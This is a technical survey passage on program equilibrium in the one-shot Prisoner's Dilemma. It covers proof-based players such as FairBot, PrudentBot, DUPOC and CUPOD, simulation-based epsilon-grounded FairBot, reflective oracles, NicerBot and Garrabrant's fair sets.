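The proofs that the two programs look for therefore exist, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 1. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues reproduce the proof. The argument uses only the facts in steps 1 and 2, so the programs still cooperate if one has an extra space or a renamed variable, or if they are written in different programming languages. They can even use axioms that contradict each other. For example, a FairBot that reasons from PA plus "PA is inconsistent" cooperates with one that reasons from PA plus "PA is consistent", because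 both can carry out every proof in PA and the proof of mutual cooperation uses only PA.

Many people find this proof correct but unsatisfying, since it doesn't seem to give either program a reason to cooperate. The forum post *inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* gives an equivalent definition of a fair program that makes the reasoning easier to follow. A program betrays its opponent if it defects even though there is a proof that the opponent cooperates. A fair program cooperates exactly when there is a proof that its opponent won't betray it.

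A fair program never betrays anyone. If there is a proof that its opponent cooperates, there is also a proof that the opponent doesn't betray it, so the fair program cooperates. Two fair programs can each prove that the other won't betray it, so both cooperate. Showing that the two definitions are equivalent still requires Löb's theorem.

The new definition comes from a result of James Payor. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, states that if PA ⊢ (□(□x → x) → x), then PA ⊢ x. Here x can stand for "everyone in the group cooperates". According to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, proofs of cooperation that use this lemma are about a third as long as those that use Löb's theorem.

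### Safety against defectors, and a missed opportunity

If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, and FairBot would cooperate with every program, including those that always defect. The FairBot that assumes "PA is inconsistent" has no such guarantee, because that assumption is presumably false.

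Two FairBots are therefore in equilibrium. A player facing FairBot could get more than 1 only if the player's program sometimes defected when FairBot cooperated, and soundness rules this out. So no replacement program can do better than FairBot, which already gets 1.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and gets 1, although it could have defected and got 2. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to fix this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. It cooperates with its own copy and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

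PrudentBot does its extra check in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, because PA alone is too weak. FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because PA has no proof that this program cooperates. But PA can't prove that no such proof exists, since that would amount to proving its own consistency.

Oesterheld is less sure that cooperating with an unconditional cooperator is a mistake. In the AXRP interview, he imagines an opposing designer who chooses at random from a list of programs. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, and so on. A program that defects against the first therefore loses the cooperation of the second.

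### Limiting the length of the proofs

Nobody could run FairBot as defined above. When no proof exists, the search never ends, so the program never gets as far as defecting. A practical version must give up at some point. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this version DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation":

```
DUPOC(k) = "if a proof of at most k characters shows that
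            other_text cooperates with my_text: cooperate, else defect"
```

DUPOC always halts, since it has only finitely many strings to check. But Löb's theorem doesn't limit how long a proof can be, so it doesn't guarantee that DUPOC finds one of k characters or fewer.

Critch (2016) closed this gap with a version of the theorem for bounded proofs. Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, and let □ₙφ mean that φ has a proof of at most n characters. Suppose that the proof system can show, for every k above some threshold, that

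□_f(k) p[k] → p[k]

where f(k) is an increasing, computable limit on proof length that stays above some multiple of the logarithm of k. Then the system can prove p[k] for every k above some other threshold. The logarithm matters because writing down the number k takes roughly log k characters.

To apply the theorem to two copies of DUPOC(k), let p[k] be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy" and let f(k) = k. By the program's definition, if p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, then p[k] is true. The theorem therefore provides a single proof that covers all large k. Adapting this proof to a particular k adds only about log k characters, so for large enough k the adapted proof fits within the k-character limit, and both copies find it and cooperate.

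When k is too small, both copies defect. The two programs can have different limits, as long as both limits are large enough. In the journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), Critch also proves cooperation between programs of different designs. Roughly, DUPOC cooperates with any program that reliably cooperates when it can easily verify that its opponent will cooperate.

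Critch and colleagues asked about 100 graduate students and faculty in computer science what two copies of DUPOC would do. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% guessed that the searches would fail and both copies would defect. The result that both cooperate is nevertheless secure. *Math for AI safety* reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalised this kind of cooperation in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, and have automated the writing of cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

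### Identical programs that defect by the same theorem

CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", reverses the default:

```
CUPOD(k) = "if a proof of at most k characters shows that
            other_text defects against my_text: defect, else cooperate"
```

CUPOD looks more generous than DUPOC because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. If its proof system is sound, it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. One might expect two copies to cooperate, since neither has obvious evidence that the other will defect.

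Critch and colleagues prove that two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other when k is large. The proof is the same as for DUPOC, with cooperation and defection swapped. Let p[k] be "CUPOD(k) defects against its copy". By the program's definition, a proof of p[k] with at most k characters would make p[k] true. The bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists for large k. Both copies find this proof and defect, so each gets 0.

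Two copies of CUPOD(10) do cooperate, because no proof of this kind fits into ten characters. Giving both copies more time to reason about each other therefore lowers each player's payoff from 1 to 0. With DUPOC, more time has the opposite effect. In both cases the players are identical programs with complete access to each other's source code, and their proofs are correct.

Oesterheld explains the difference in the AXRP interview by relabeling the moves A and B. Any program that plays A if it can prove that its opponent plays A, and otherwise plays B, will play A against its copy. The theorem does not depend on payoffs, so the designer has to make sure that A is the better move for both players. Critch and colleagues suggest that two human institutions could similarly begin to defect once they open their records to each other, if they had cooperated only because neither knew enough to predict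 that the other would defect.

The program CIMCIC, short for "Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation from the opponent", comes closer to the reasoning in the twin argument. It looks for a proof of the statement "if this program cooperates, so does its opponent". When CIMCIC plays its exact copy, both halves of the statement are the same claim, so the proof is trivial and doesn't need Löb's theorem.

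CIMCIC is also safe from exploitation. Against a program that always defects, the statement "if CIMCIC cooperates, so does its opponent" is true because CIMCIC defects. But CIMCIC can't find a proof of the statement in a sound proof system, because finding one would make it cooperate, and the statement would then be false.

### Simulation with a small chance of stopping

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* repairs copycat without any proofs. The program, which later papers call ε-grounded FairBot, sometimes cooperates without looking at its opponent:

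```
with probability ε: cooperate
otherwise: run other_text with my_text as its input, and play the same move
```

When this program plays its copy, the top-level program may start a simulation of its opponent, which may start another simulation, and so on. At each level the chain stops with probability ε. The probability that it goes beyond n levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the program halts with probability 1. Let N be the number of levels, including the top one. Then

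P(N = n) = (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ε

and the mean of N is 1/ε. At ε = 0.05, the program goes through 20 levels on average, which means the top level and 19 nested simulations. It goes beyond 100 levels about 0.6% of the time.

The deepest level always cooperates, because the chain can only end with the instruction to cooperate. Each level above copies the move of the level below it, so the top-level program cooperates too. Both players cooperate with probability 1, not just ε. If the instruction in the first line were "defect" instead, both would always defect.

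Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The deepest simulation acts as the first round, and each level above it as the next. But the actual game is played only once, so the earlier rounds take place only inside the programs.

To see whether the opponent can gain by doing something else, let player 1 use ε-grounded FairBot, and let player 2 submit any program that halts and cooperates with probability q against it. The simulated copy of player 2's program receives the same text as the real one, so it also cooperates with probability q. Player 1 therefore cooperates with probability

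p = ε + (1 − ε)q

and player 2's expected payoff is

U2 = 2p − q = 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q

If ε is below 1/2, this rises with q, so player 2 does best by cooperating for certain and gets 1. If ε is exactly 1/2, every q gives 1. If ε is above 1/2, player 2 does best by defecting and gets 2ε, because player 1 cooperates unconditionally too often. Two copies therefore form a program equilibrium when 0 < ε ≤ 1/2.

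By the same calculation, the limit is 1 − c/b when cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses c = 1 and b = 3, so the limit there is 2/3.

The two players may use different values of ε, and one may even use plain copycat (ε = 0). If one player uses copycat, the chain is about twice as long on average, because only every other level can stop it. If both do, the chain never stops. NicerBot, discussed in a later section, replaces the simulation with a query to an oracle.

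### How proof and simulation compare

Simulation is much easier to put into practice than proof search, because the time needed to search every string of up to k characters grows exponentially with k. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 50, and a useful proof would be far longer. Critch and colleagues reply that their theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. A program that tried the known proof of cooperation first would finish in a fraction of a second against its copy. This helps only if the designers can anticipate which proof they will need.

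It may also be impossible to prove anything useful about the opponent's output. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, which a simulator would only have to run. This is less of a problem when the opponent is an exact copy, because CIMCIC can prove that its copy's cooperation follows from its own without analysing how either program works. In the AXRP interview, Filan suggests treating the proofs as a model of players who have good beliefs about each other, and Oesterheld agrees. It is uncertain whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

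Filan objects that two ε-grounded FairBots waste effort simulating each other, even though the result is never in doubt. Oesterheld answers that a clever compiler could detect the pattern and return "cooperate" without running the simulations.

A more serious problem is that ε-grounded FairBot may never halt if its opponent doesn't. Time limits can help, but they can also prevent cooperation. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for up to a second and defects if it has no answer by then. BudgetBot can cooperate with ε-grounded FairBot, but it may run out of time before the simulation finishes.

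With three players, if each program simulates both of its opponents with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. At ε = 0.05 that is 1.9, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this problem for programs that share random numbers.

Against a program that always defects, FairBot gets 0, while ε-grounded FairBot has an expected payoff of −ε. Halving ε halves this loss but doubles the mean depth of the simulations in self-play, which is 1/ε. At ε = 0.05 the expected loss is 0.05, which seems small enough to accept in order to avoid a search for proofs.

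FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot also cooperate with each other, which Oesterheld proves with another application of Löb's theorem. If PA proves that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then FairBot cooperates. ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates too, whether it stops at once or copies FairBot's move. PA can therefore prove that if ε-grounded FairBot's cooperation is provable, then ε-grounded FairBot cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that it cooperates. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, so ε-grounded FairBot does too. CIMCIC also cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot.

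The original PrudentBot defects against ε-grounded FairBot because it requires proof that its opponent always defects against defectors, and ε-grounded FairBot does so only with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld's slightly modified version relaxes this requirement to a probability of at least θ, and it cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot when θ is at most 1 − ε.

The table gives the expected payoff to the program at the top of each column, using ε = 0.05, the original PrudentBot, and proof searches with no length limit.

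| Opponent | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | ε-grounded FairBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its exact copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its copy with an extra space | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always cooperates | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Always defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| FairBot | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ε-grounded FairBot | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Proof-based programs do not always cooperate with one another, even if each cooperates with its own copy and is safe from exploitation. A comment on the forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* gives the example of a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. By Löb's theorem, this program cooperates with its copy. But PrudentBot defects against it, because PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent cannot prove that the program defects against defectors. The program defects as well, and both players get 0.

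## Reflective oracles, and why sharing one is not enough

Two copies of a best-response program defect even if each predicts the other correctly. But it isn't obvious that correct predictions are possible, because each program's move depends on its prediction of the other's. If each simulates the other before moving, neither ever moves. Binmore made a similar point in 1987, arguing that a program can perfectly predict any opposing program only when it isn't playing the game itself.

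Reflective oracles avoid this problem. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines them as devices that truthfully answer questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the same device. In a comment on Fallenstein's forum post *Topological truth predicates* (2014), Christiano recalls that he and Taylor worked out a version in April 2013, after he had discussed the idea with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In the post itself, Fallenstein reached much the same result in the language of set theory.

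### Why a halting oracle does not help

A halting oracle is an idealised device that reports whether an ordinary program will ever finish. A player with a halting oracle could predict any ordinary, non-randomising opponent by checking that it finishes and then running it. But an opponent that also consults a halting oracle is not an ordinary program, so the player's oracle isn't guaranteed to work on it.

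We can't simply extend the guarantee to programs that use the oracle. Consider this one:

```
"ask the oracle whether this program finishes; if yes, loop forever, else stop"
```

If the oracle says yes, the program loops forever, and if it says no, the program stops, so both answers are wrong. A second, stronger oracle could correctly describe every program that uses the first one, but it could not describe two players who both used the second. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes the same pattern for prediction in general. An oracle with fixed answers is too weak to compute the best predictor for the hypotheses it makes available. A stronger oracle can compute that predictor but also adds new hypotheses, so the problem returns.

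### The definition

Let M be a program that outputs 1 or 0, or perhaps runs forever. M may flip coins and may consult the oracle O. A question to the oracle consists of the text of M and a threshold p, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. It asks, roughly, "does M output 1 with probability above p?" The oracle always answers 1 (yes) or 0 (no), and it is reflective if it obeys two rules for every M and p:

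If P(M outputs 1) > p, then O answers 1.

If P(M outputs 0) > 1 − p, then O answers 0.

When neither condition holds, the oracle may give either answer or pick one at random. The conditions can't both hold, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1. If M always produces an output, the second condition means that M outputs 1 with probability below p. In that case, either answer is allowed only when p equals the probability that M outputs 1.

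The oracle has more freedom when a program may run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5, but the rules don't restrict its answers in between. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, which requires the oracle to answer as if M output 1 with one fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5.

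Because of this freedom, a reflective oracle can't replace a halting oracle. If a program never finishes, the oracle may answer as though it had finished and output 1. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that no single program can decide whether other programs halt by consulting whichever reflective oracle it is given.

Each call to the oracle uses fresh randomness, so two players who ask the same question may get different answers if the oracle can randomise. Sharing an oracle is therefore different from sharing a coin flip.

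### The liar machine

The most obvious threat to such an oracle is a program that asks about itself and does the opposite:

```
liar = "ask the oracle whether this program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2;
        if the answer is 1: output 0, else output 1"
```

Let r be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this question. The liar then outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. There are three cases:

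- If r is below 1/2, the liar outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The oracle must then answer 1 for certain, so r would have to be 1, which is a contradiction.
- If r is above 1/2, the liar outputs 0 with probability above 1/2. The oracle must then answer 0 for certain, so r would have to be 0, which is also a contradiction.
- If r is exactly 1/2, the liar outputs 1 with probability 1/2. The threshold equals the true probability, so the oracle may randomise, and there is no contradiction.

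Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question with a fair coin flip. The coin is fair only because the liar's threshold is 1/2. With a threshold of 0.7, the liar would have to output 1 with probability 0.7, so the oracle would answer 1 with probability 0.3.

The oracle still gives definite answers to other questions about the original liar. It always answers yes when asked whether the liar outputs 1 with probability above 0.49, and always answers no when asked the same about 0.51. Anyone who consults the oracle can therefore learn that the liar outputs 1 with probability 1/2, but not which output it will produce this time, because that depends on a random answer that the oracle gives only to the liar.

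### Why reflective oracles exist

A reflective oracle has to deal with every possible program at once, including programs that ask about each other in complicated loops. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists by a fixed-point argument. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. Describe a candidate oracle by an infinite list of numbers, one for each question, giving the probability that it answers 1.
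2. Work out how every program would behave if it consulted this candidate.
3. Write down the answers that would be true of those programs. The entry for a question is 1 if the program's probability of outputting 1 is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. If they are equal, any entry from 0 to 1 is allowed, so there may be many correct lists.
4. Look for a candidate that is one of its own correct lists. Its answers are true of the programs that consult it, so it is a reflective oracle.

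The liar shows why randomisation matters in step 3. The correct answer is 1 when a candidate's r is below 1/2, and 0 when r is above 1/2. A graph of the correct answer against r therefore drops from 1 to 0 at r = 1/2. Without randomisation, it would jump over the diagonal, where the correct answer equals r. Randomisation allows every answer from 0 to 1 at r = 1/2, so a vertical segment fills the gap and crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

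Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in a version for infinite lists, extends this picture to all questions at once. The theorem requires that mixing two correct lists always gives another correct list, and that whenever the correct lists change abruptly, they pass through a case where the intermediate answers are also allowed. Both requirements hold here. For programs that may run forever, the proof replaces the probability in step 2 with a value that must be consistent from one step of the computation to the next, which leaves some freedom in how to count the runs that never finish.

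Economists usually use the same kind of theorem to prove that Nash equilibria exist. Fallenstein and colleagues construct an ordinary game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers to a finite set of questions, provided that the questions refer only to one another and the programs consult the oracle a limited number of times. The game for the liar has three players. The first player's probability of choosing 1 represents the oracle's answer. The second has to choose 1 with the same probability, so that the first player's payoff can depend on that probability. The third makes the second match the first by playing a guessing game against the second.

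### Many oracles, all of them truthful

The fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one reflective oracle, but there are infinitely many. The simplest reason is that an oracle may break ties in any way. If M flips a fair coin, then for every probability p from 0 to 1, some reflective oracle answers 1 with probability p when asked about M and the threshold 1/2.

There can also be several consistent answers for a program that agrees with the oracle about itself:

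```
conformist = "ask the oracle whether this program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2;
              output the answer"
```

If the oracle always answers 1, the conformist always outputs 1, so the answer is true. The same holds if it always answers 0. A fair coin flip is also consistent, but no other probability is.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove a stronger existence theorem that lets us extend each of these to a full oracle. For any set of questions, and any fixed answers to all the others, there is an oracle that gives the fixed answers and is truthful about every question in the set. We can therefore fix the answer about the conformist at 0, 1/2 or 1 and use the theorem to get the rest. The resulting oracles all obey the same rules, but the conformist behaves differently with each one. So even a complete description of a program may not determine what it will do unless we also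 specify which reflective oracle it consults.

### Finding a probability by binary search

The oracle answers only yes or no, but a player can use it to find another program's probability of cooperating to any precision. From here on, an output of 1 means "cooperate" and 0 means "defect". The player first asks about the threshold 1/2. Depending on the answer, it asks next about 1/4 or 3/4, and each further question halves the range that remains. If the other program cooperates with probability 0.3, the first five questions go like this:

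| Threshold | Answer | Remaining range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 0.28125 | 1 | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |

After n questions the range is 1/2ⁿ wide. Ten questions narrow it to less than 0.001, and twenty to less than a millionth. The forum post *reflective oracles and superationality* notes that the number of questions needed for a precision of δ grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

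If a threshold equals the true probability, the oracle's answer may be random, but the search still converges on that probability. Suppose the true probability is 1/2. Whichever answer the oracle gives to the first question, 1/2 is an endpoint of the remaining range, and all later answers narrow the range towards it. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the search never runs the other program and uses only its description. Two programs can therefore query the oracle about each other without starting the endless chain of simulations that defeats copycat.

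A search that stops after finitely many questions only narrows the probability to a small range. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) describes how a program can still reproduce the probability exactly, without ever learning it. At each stage of the search, the program flips a fair coin. On heads it outputs the oracle's answer to the current question, and on tails it moves on to the next question. The answers in the table, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, are the first binary digits of 0.3. The program outputs the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, so it outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3. On average it stops after two questions.

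### A best-response program with an oracle

A best-response program could look up q by binary search, estimate its payoff from each move and choose the larger. This works unless the two payoffs are equal, in which case no finite amount of searching shows that they are. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the problem by putting the whole comparison into a single question:

```
test = "run other_text to get the other player's move;
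        c = my payoff if I cooperate against that move, d = my payoff if I defect,
        both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1;
        output 1 with probability (1 + c − d)/2"
```

best_response = "if the oracle answers 1 to (test, 1/2): cooperate, else defect"
```

The test outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when cooperating has the higher expected payoff, averaged over the other player's possible moves. The oracle then answers 1 and the program cooperates. If defecting has the higher expected payoff, the oracle answers 0 and the program defects. If the two payoffs are equal, the oracle may answer either way, but its answer doesn't affect the program's expected payoff. With more than two moves, a program can compare the first two, then compare the better one with the third, and so on.

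When two best-response programs play each other, their definitions are circular. Player 1's test runs player 2's program, which queries the oracle about player 2's test, which in turn runs player 1's program. Both programs still finish because neither player runs a test. Each sends the text of its test to the oracle, gets one answer and moves.

### Why these programs play a Nash equilibrium

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the moves of such programs form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their questions truthfully. If every answer is truthful, each program plays only moves with the highest expected payoff given the other programs' actual move probabilities, as a Nash equilibrium requires. If any answer is untruthful, some program sometimes plays a move with a lower expected payoff than another move would have, so the outcome is not an equilibrium.

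In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. If both players made definite choices and predicted each other perfectly, no pair of choices would be consistent, because the loser would always want to switch. With an oracle, player 1 in effect asks whether player 2 chooses heads with probability above 1/2, and player 2 asks whether player 1 chooses tails with probability above 1/2. Player 1 then copies player 2's more likely choice, while player 2 does the opposite of player 1's, so the only consistent outcome is for both to choose heads with probability 1/2. All the randomness comes from the oracle's answers, since neither program contains an instruction to flip a coin.

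Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a finite game whose payoffs are rational numbers, some reflective oracle makes the best-response programs play it. For example, suppose two programs each choose which side of the road to drive on, and each gets 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Each program drives on the left if the other does so with probability above 1/2. With some reflective oracles both drive on the left, and with others both drive on the right. With still others, each program chooses each side with probability 1/2, so they choose different sides half the time, even if the programs are identical.

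In 2014, a reader of *Topological truth predicates* asked whether this meant that the oracle determines which equilibrium the players reach. Fallenstein agreed that the choice "gets outsourced to the oracle".

### Two copies still defect

Now let both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma submit the same best-response program, with identical source text, and let them share a reflective oracle. The payoffs run from −1 to 2, so we rescale them by adding 1 and dividing by 3. The test then gives these values:

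| Other player's move | c (cooperate) | d (defect) | Probability that the test outputs 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Defects | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Whatever the other player does, the test outputs 1 with probability 1/3. This is below 1/2, so the oracle must answer 0. Both programs therefore defect, and each player gets 0.

The programs defect even though they can predict each other correctly. Either one can find by binary search that q, the other's probability of cooperating, is 0. Since the two texts are identical, this is also its own probability of cooperating. But knowing this doesn't affect its choice, because the test holds the other player's move fixed when it compares cooperating with defecting. Fallenstein and colleagues say that they are implementing causal decision theory.

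A different reflective oracle would not help, because the Nash equilibrium theorem applies to all of them and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game. Randomising doesn't help either, because the oracle can randomise only when the probability being tested equals the threshold, and the test's probability of 1/3 never does.

The copies still defect if the oracle gives them correlated answers. The *MIRIx Stanford report*, written by participants in a 2015 workshop, describes replacing the separate random answers with a single random draw that fixes all the oracle's answers at once. Programs of this kind can then take account of correlations among the other players' moves, but they still ignore any correlation between those moves and their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma there is only one other player, so there are no correlations among other players to take into account.

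We can get cooperation by changing the test so that it assigns the same move to both players. Then c would be the payoff from mutual cooperation, which is 2/3, and d would be the payoff from mutual defection, which is 1/3. The test would output 1 with probability 2/3, so the oracle would answer 1 and both copies would cooperate. Functional decision theory recommends comparing these two payoffs when both players run the same procedure.

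However, the changed test is safe only against a copy. Against a program that always defects, a program using it would still cooperate and get −1. The program could use the changed test only when the two texts are identical, and the original test otherwise. It would then play just like CliqueBot, which needs no oracle.

Evidential decision theory suggests another change, in which each player asks how the other is likely to move given each of its own possible moves. The workshop participants tried to define an equilibrium for players who reason this way, and mutual cooperation satisfied their definition. A commenter then showed that the definition was very permissive, because it allowed almost any belief about what would follow from a move that a player never makes. One of the participants replied that the definition was probably wrong and proposed a replacement, which was also faulty. A reflective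 oracle doesn't supply beliefs about moves that are never made, since it reports only how likely each program is to cooperate. Conditional oracles, which a later section describes, are meant to supply them.

Fallenstein knew about the problem from the start. When the same reader asked whether these agents would defect in a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, Fallenstein said they would and added, "I'm not advocating this as a desirable feature".

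Later proposals change how the programs respond or which oracle they consult. In *reflective oracles and superationality*, the programs shift their probabilities whenever a small change would benefit both players. Wyeth (2025) suggests in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that agents that learn from their own actions would probably need a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle in games against copies, but had not yet studied the question. According to *cooperative oracles introduction*, such an oracle only selects among the fixed points that the programs allow. Two best-response programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma allow only one fixed point, so a cooperative oracle can help only programs that respond to each other in some other way.

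## Programs that match each other, and the outcomes they can both accept

The simplest alternative to best response is to match. A matching program cooperates with exactly the probability with which it predicts that the other player will cooperate:

```
matching = "ask the oracle about other_text, and cooperate with
            exactly the probability with which it cooperates"
```

The binary search with coin flips does this exactly, so the matching program is a version of copycat that always reaches a move.

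If the opponent cooperates with probability q, then p = q and the payoffs are

U1 = 2q − q = q

U2 = 2p − q = q

When a matching program plays, both players get the same payoff, which is never below 0. The opponent's designer can raise this payoff only by making the opponent cooperate more. So the matching program is safe against defectors and rewards cooperation. But it has a problem when it plays against its own copy.

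### Every level of cooperation is consistent

Two matching programs must satisfy p = q, so any shared value from 0 to 1 is a solution. If their texts are identical, each program's question about the other is also a question about itself. The matching program is then a smoother version of the conformist, with a continuum of consistent probabilities instead of three.

Each solution corresponds to some reflective oracle. For example, suppose the oracle answers questions about the two players as if both cooperated with probability 0.3. Both programs then do cooperate with probability 0.3, so the answers are true. The extension theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues supplies truthful answers to all other questions. Each player gets 0.3 with this oracle, but can get 0 or 1 with a different one. Since the programs and payoffs are the same in every case, whether the copies cooperate depends only on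 the oracle.

If the oracle makes two matching programs defect, either designer could have done better with a program that always cooperates, since the other designer's matching program would then have cooperated too and both players would have got 1. The same is true for every p below 1. The two programs are therefore in equilibrium only at the fixed point of mutual cooperation, but the definition of a reflective oracle gives no reason to expect that fixed point over the others.

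### NicerBot

Jessica Taylor, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, proposed a small change that removes the ambiguity. Her program, NicerBot, sometimes cooperates without asking about its opponent:

```
NicerBot = "with probability ε: cooperate
            otherwise: cooperate with the same probability as other_text,
            by asking the oracle"
```

Two copies must satisfy

p = ε + (1 − ε)q

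q = ε + (1 − ε)p

To solve these, look at how far each player falls short of certain cooperation. The first equation gives 1 − p = (1 − ε)(1 − q), and the second gives 1 − q = (1 − ε)(1 − p). Putting the second into the first,

1 − p = (1 − ε)²(1 − p)

When 0 < ε ≤ 1, the factor (1 − ε)² is less than 1, so this can hold only if 1 − p = 0. Therefore p = q = 1.

Suppose, for example, that ε is 0.05 and the oracle's answers imply that both copies cooperate with probability 0.6. Each would then cooperate with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.62, so the answers would be false. The same happens at every probability below 1. A reflective oracle's answers must be true, so the only remaining solution is probability 1, and two NicerBots cooperate whichever reflective oracle they share.

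NicerBot is the oracle counterpart of ε-grounded FairBot from *Robust program equilibrium*, which runs its opponent instead of querying an oracle about it. With an oracle, a smaller ε requires no extra computation. Two copies with an ε of one in a million still cooperate for certain, and the average number of queries stays at two or fewer. But ε can't be 0, because NicerBot would then be the matching program again, and the whole continuum of outcomes would be possible.

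The price is the same as for ε-grounded FairBot, an expected loss of ε against a program that always defects. Against an opponent that cooperates with probability q, the gap between the two payoffs is

U2 − U1 = 3(p − q) = 3ε(1 − q)

so every opponent that ever defects gets slightly more than NicerBot does.

Kosoy (2015), in *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, reached the same program in a different way. There, each player chooses a rule that takes the other's move and m coin flips and returns a move. Every rule must have at least one move that it plays with positive probability whatever the other player does. This rules out always copying the other player's move, and it ensures that any two rules determine a single set of probabilities. Kosoy conjectures that the game has only one stable equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In it, both rules always answer cooperation with cooperation,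 and answer defection with cooperation with probability 2⁻ᵐ. This is NicerBot with ε = 2⁻ᵐ, the smallest positive probability that m coin flips can produce.

Two rules that always defect are also in equilibrium in this game, but Kosoy considers this equilibrium unstable because other rules do just as well against a defector and better against everyone else. The conjecture also depends on the payoffs. In a reply to a reader, Kosoy says that "nicer bots" stop being an equilibrium if mutual cooperation gives each player less than the average of what a lone defector and a lone cooperator get, which is not the case with the payoffs used here.

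### Cooperating without the small loss

A loss of ε hardly matters in practice if ε can be one in a million, but it is unsatisfying in theory, and it led to a research problem. According to a reply in the comments on Garrabrant (2017), *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining*, the group behind the post had been trying to improve on NicerBot or prove that nobody could. They wanted a program that cooperates with its copy under every reflective oracle and is never exploited in expectation, even by ε.

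CliqueBot meets both conditions as they stand, and it needs no oracle. The problem is interesting only for programs that respond to what the other player does and ignore how its source code is written. If such a program responds to nothing except q, a short argument shows that it can't meet both conditions:

1. Against an opponent that always defects, the program's payoff is −p. To avoid any loss, it must choose p = 0 when q = 0.
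2. Now let it play its copy, and suppose the oracle's answers imply that both copies always defect. Each copy sees q = 0, so each chooses 0, and the answers are true.
3. Some reflective oracle therefore makes the two copies defect.

NicerBot avoids step 2 only because it breaks the rule in step 1. The argument doesn't cover programs that use more information, such as how the opponent would treat a third program, or FairBot, which looks for proofs. But programs that respond only to probabilities can't meet both conditions. Garrabrant's approach keeps the protection against exploitation and gives up cooperation under every oracle. The programs only rule out the outcomes they don't accept, and something else has to choose among the rest.

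### Fair sets

In Garrabrant's framework, each player has a fair set, which is the set of outcomes where that player does not regard itself as exploited. An outcome is a pair of probabilities (p, q). Garrabrant points out that "fair" is one-sided, because a player may find it fair to exploit others.

Suppose each player regards itself as exploited whenever the other gets more. Since U2 − U1 = 3(p − q), player 2 gets more exactly when p is greater than q. The two fair sets are therefore

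F1 = all outcomes with p ≤ q

F2 = all outcomes with q ≤ p

The outcomes that both players accept are those with p = q, which are also the fixed points of two matching programs. A single matching program is a little stricter than F1, since it never cooperates less than its opponent. This difference disappears between copies, because each copy's limit stops the other from cooperating less.

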